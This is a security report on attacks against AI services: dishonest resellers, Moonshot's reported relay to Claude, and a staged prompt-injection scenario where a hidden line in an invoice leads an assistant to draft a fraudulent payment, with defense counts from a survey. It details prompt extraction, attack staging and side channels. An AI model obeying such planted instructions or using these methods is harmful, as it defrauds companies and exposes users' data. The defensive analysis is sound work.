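Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can query it, but the protection depends on every partner keeping its credentials secure. Suppose 50 partners each give 20 employees access, and each employee's credentials have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A provider can reduce the risk by accepting credentials only from approved devices, and partners can remove access from employees who no longer need it.

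### Resellers between customer and provider

An attacker who buys access through a reseller still uses the API channel, but the provider may see only the reseller's account. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records of suspicious activity. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took a similar step in July, working with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through those providers' services.

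The reseller can also be the attacker. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the reseller's system holds the complete prompt and answer in readable form, even though both connections are encrypted. The reseller can therefore alter every term in the formula o = g(f(x, c)) by editing the customer's input and context, substituting another model, and changing the answer on its way back.

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They sent the same questions to the resellers and the official APIs and compared how often the answers were right. Seven of the ten cheap resellers differed noticeably from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When the researchers repeated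 the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 reseller-model pairs had changed between normal and suspicious.

A difference in the answers may mean that a reseller substituted a cheaper model, but changed instructions or settings could also cause it. With an open-weight model, a customer can compare the answers with those of the published weights. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that did this for Llama models and found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints. Customers of a closed model have no weights to compare with, so they need access to the official API.

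Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one reseller, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. A reseller may have added hidden text to the prompt or miscounted the tokens, and the customer cannot tell which.

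Four resellers also returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off. If the invoice assistant used such a reseller and carried out every call it received, it might draft a payment nobody had requested. The developer can prevent this by having the application check each call against a list of permitted actions.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 resellers and found nine that inserted malicious code, one among 28 paid services and eight among 400 free ones. Another 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. These results don't conflict, because if the same share of all resellers inserted malicious code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Two of the resellers also attacked only under certain conditions, so a simple test could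 miss them.

Customers who run the forwarding software themselves avoid the reseller but still face some risk. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that in March 2026 someone released credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a widely used forwarding program. A more thorough fix is for the reseller to run the program in hardware-protected memory and let customers verify it by attestation before they send anything, but dishonest resellers have little reason to agree to this.

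### Moonshot's relay to Claude

Moonshot sells access to its Kimi models. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages about six requests per account per day, which would look like light use by ordinary customers.

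Moonshot's customers had ordinary access to Kimi, through a product or an API. When Moonshot relayed their requests to Claude, they also became indirect users of Claude without knowing it. Moonshot was an API customer of Anthropic under false names, and as the middleman it could see all of its own customers' data. It also saved some of the exchanges to train its models, which makes the relay part of the distillation campaigns.

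The relay exposed information to Anthropic that Moonshot's customers had not meant to share with that company. One person, whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to track an individual. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise exposed passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies. If a company had approved Kimi after checking where Moonshot stored its data, that check would not have covered the data sent to Anthropic.

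The relay would also have confused anyone preparing an attack. Tests on "Kimi" might have measured Claude's weaknesses, and the results would have stopped applying when Moonshot switched back. Fingerprinting could in principle have exposed the substitution, but it can miss a relay that forwards only some requests. DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of running a similar relay, reportedly forwarded only selected requests from people using certain coding tools, so a customer who tested it in an ordinary chat could have received only DeepSeek's own answers.

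This evidence also comes from Anthropic's unpublished records. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry has said there is no factual or legal basis for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, but that statement does not directly address the relay. Anthropic can ban the accounts, but only Moonshot can guarantee that its customers' requests are answered by Kimi.

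### One attack on the invoice assistant, in four stages

Suppose a dishonest supplier has an accomplice on the company's staff, and they want to redirect a payment meant for the printers. The accomplice starts in the assistant's chat window, using a few fingerprinting questions to infer which model it probably uses and several more to extract much of the system prompt. The pair now know what to practice on. The developer could have limited the assistant to questions about invoices and kept the company's payment rules out of the prompt. The company could have noticed the odd questions in its logs, but they would look like normal traffic from a business customer to the provider.

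The supplier then opens an account with the provider and builds an imitation of the assistant from the same model, the recovered prompt and some made-up invoices. They try different versions of a hidden sentence that says the printers have a new bank account, until one works in most tests. MITRE calls this stage AI Attack Staging and warns that defenders can do little about the parts that happen offline, such as tests on a downloaded model. The provider could have acted here because the supplier used its service, but a few dozen tests with invoices look like ordinary development work.

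Next, the supplier emails a real invoice containing the hidden sentence. A model that can act with the company's permissions can now read it. The company could have had staff inspect invoices before they reached the mailbox, although staff would miss white text on a white background. The developer could have kept invoice text away from the model that chooses actions. The provider could have trained the model to resist such instructions or screened the incoming text.

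Finally, an employee asks the assistant to pay the printers. The assistant's search also brings up the supplier's invoice, and the model uses its payment tool to draft a transfer to the new account. If the approver accepts the draft, the supplier gets the money. The developer could have restricted the search to the printers' own invoices, and the accounting software could have rejected any account number that was not in the vendor records. The approver could have called the printers on a number from the company's files.

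An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures could matter. Suppose the search brings up the doctored invoice 50% of the time, the model follows its instructions 60% of the time, and the approver misses the change 30% of the time. One attempt then succeeds 9% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3). If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 61%. Training the model to follow such instructions half as often reduces that chance to 37%. The rule about account numbers reduces it to zero, unless the attacker can also change the vendor records.

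The provider's servers handle both the supplier's tests and the finished invoice, so in principle the provider could match the two. But it would have to compare different customers' private prompts, and the supplier could avoid a match by rewording the sentence slightly before sending it.

Zhou and colleagues give a different example of a combined attack, on an application that reads web pages and calls a commercial model through a reseller. Instructions on a web page enter the model's context, and the application sends that context to the attacker. Another customer of the same provider recovers the system prompt from the timing of a shared cache. Meanwhile, the reseller switches to a cheaper model and overstates the number of tokens.

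Each step of the invoice attack helps with the next, but only the theft of the context depends on an earlier step. A developer who blocked the malicious web page would still have a leaking cache and a dishonest reseller. The cache step is the least certain. Zhou and colleagues cite PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructed prompts token by token from serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang, but Gu and colleagues could not do the same against a commercial API.

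### The five channels compared

The table describes the usual case for each channel. A reseller or a stolen key mainly changes the column on cost and traceability.

| Channel | Information | Attack development | Input | Cost and traceability | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference API | Full answers, sometimes with logprobs or training losses | Repeated tests with any prompt | Whole prompts, and changes to the weights where fine-tuning is available | A fee per query and an account, which may be false or stolen | The provider |
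| Product user | Final answers, and anything the product leaks | Tests on the real target, which its owner can log | The user's part of the prompt | Often free or cheap, usually with a login | The developer, and the company that grants logins |
| Content | Usually nothing, unless the product sends data out | Very little, so attackers practice elsewhere | Documents, web pages, signs or sounds | Almost free, often with no account | The developer, by limiting what the model can do, with help from the provider |
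| Neighbour | Confirmed guesses, conversation topics, sometimes a model's design or weights | Limited, unless the attacker recovers the weights | Usually none, though Rowhammer can damage a model | An account, a view of the traffic or physical closeness; watching leaves little trace | The provider or the operator of the shared machine |
| Host system | Up to everything, including weights and other users' prompts | Unlimited offline tests with a copy of the weights | Whole prompts, or new weights | Expensive in a guarded data center, cheap on an exposed server or one's own phone; offline use is invisible | The operator of the host, but nobody if the attacker owns the device |

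### Where protection is thin

The people who depend on the product can close few of these channels. Zhou and colleagues examined 120 studies of language models offered as services, of which 52 described attacks, 18 were measurements or benchmarks, and 50 proposed defenses. Customers (developers or users) can deploy 20 of the defenses without the provider's help. The other 30 require the provider to change the model or the software that runs it.

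Zhou and colleagues also list the attacker that each defense targets. Of the 20 defenses that customers can deploy, seven address malicious content, seven address users who send harmful queries or try to extract private data, six address a dishonest provider or middleman, and none addresses neighbours. Customers are best placed to defend against malicious content, because they can deploy seven of the sample's ten defenses against it, including CaMeL.

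Protection against the provider is much weaker. Customers can use six defenses. Five disguise or hold back sensitive parts of the prompt, and the sixth is the comparison with published weights. The disguises protect names and other identifiers better than they protect the general meaning of a request. The invoice assistant could replace a supplier's name with a code, but the provider would still see that the company was behind on its payments.

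Only one of the 50 defenses, SafeKV, targets neighbours. It lets customers share cached text only if a detector judges the text not to be sensitive, so its protection depends on the detector. None of the defenses targets attackers who tamper with training data or model files, or who try to run up costs. In the OverThink attack, puzzles hidden in a document made reasoning models work up to 46 times as long without changing the answer. A supplier could do this to the invoice assistant, and the company would pay for the extra tokens. A limit on tokens per request would contain the cost but could also cut off answers to some difficult, legitimate questions.

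Researchers included a production service in 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies (64%), but in only 15 of the 50 defense studies (30%). Part of the gap is understandable, because anyone with an account can attack a commercial model, while an outside researcher can't retrain it or rewrite its serving software to test a defense. Still, a company choosing among these defenses will often have to rely on results from small open models.

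The counts describe only this sample, not the whole field. Zhou and colleagues searched for work up to June 2026, but recent papers are underrepresented. They tried to cover smaller research areas fully but included only representative studies from the largest area, which is whether models follow their rules. One author classified all 120 studies and a second checked 30. The two agreed less often than usual on whether a customer could deploy a defense. The sample also leaves out general cloud and hardware security, so a lack of studies on break-ins does not mean that host systems lack defenses.

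Only seven of the 120 studies cover more than one layer of a service, and none tests how defenses at different layers work together. For example, a provider could run a model in hardware-protected memory and still let customers share a cache, but none of the studies tests whether the cache would still leak.
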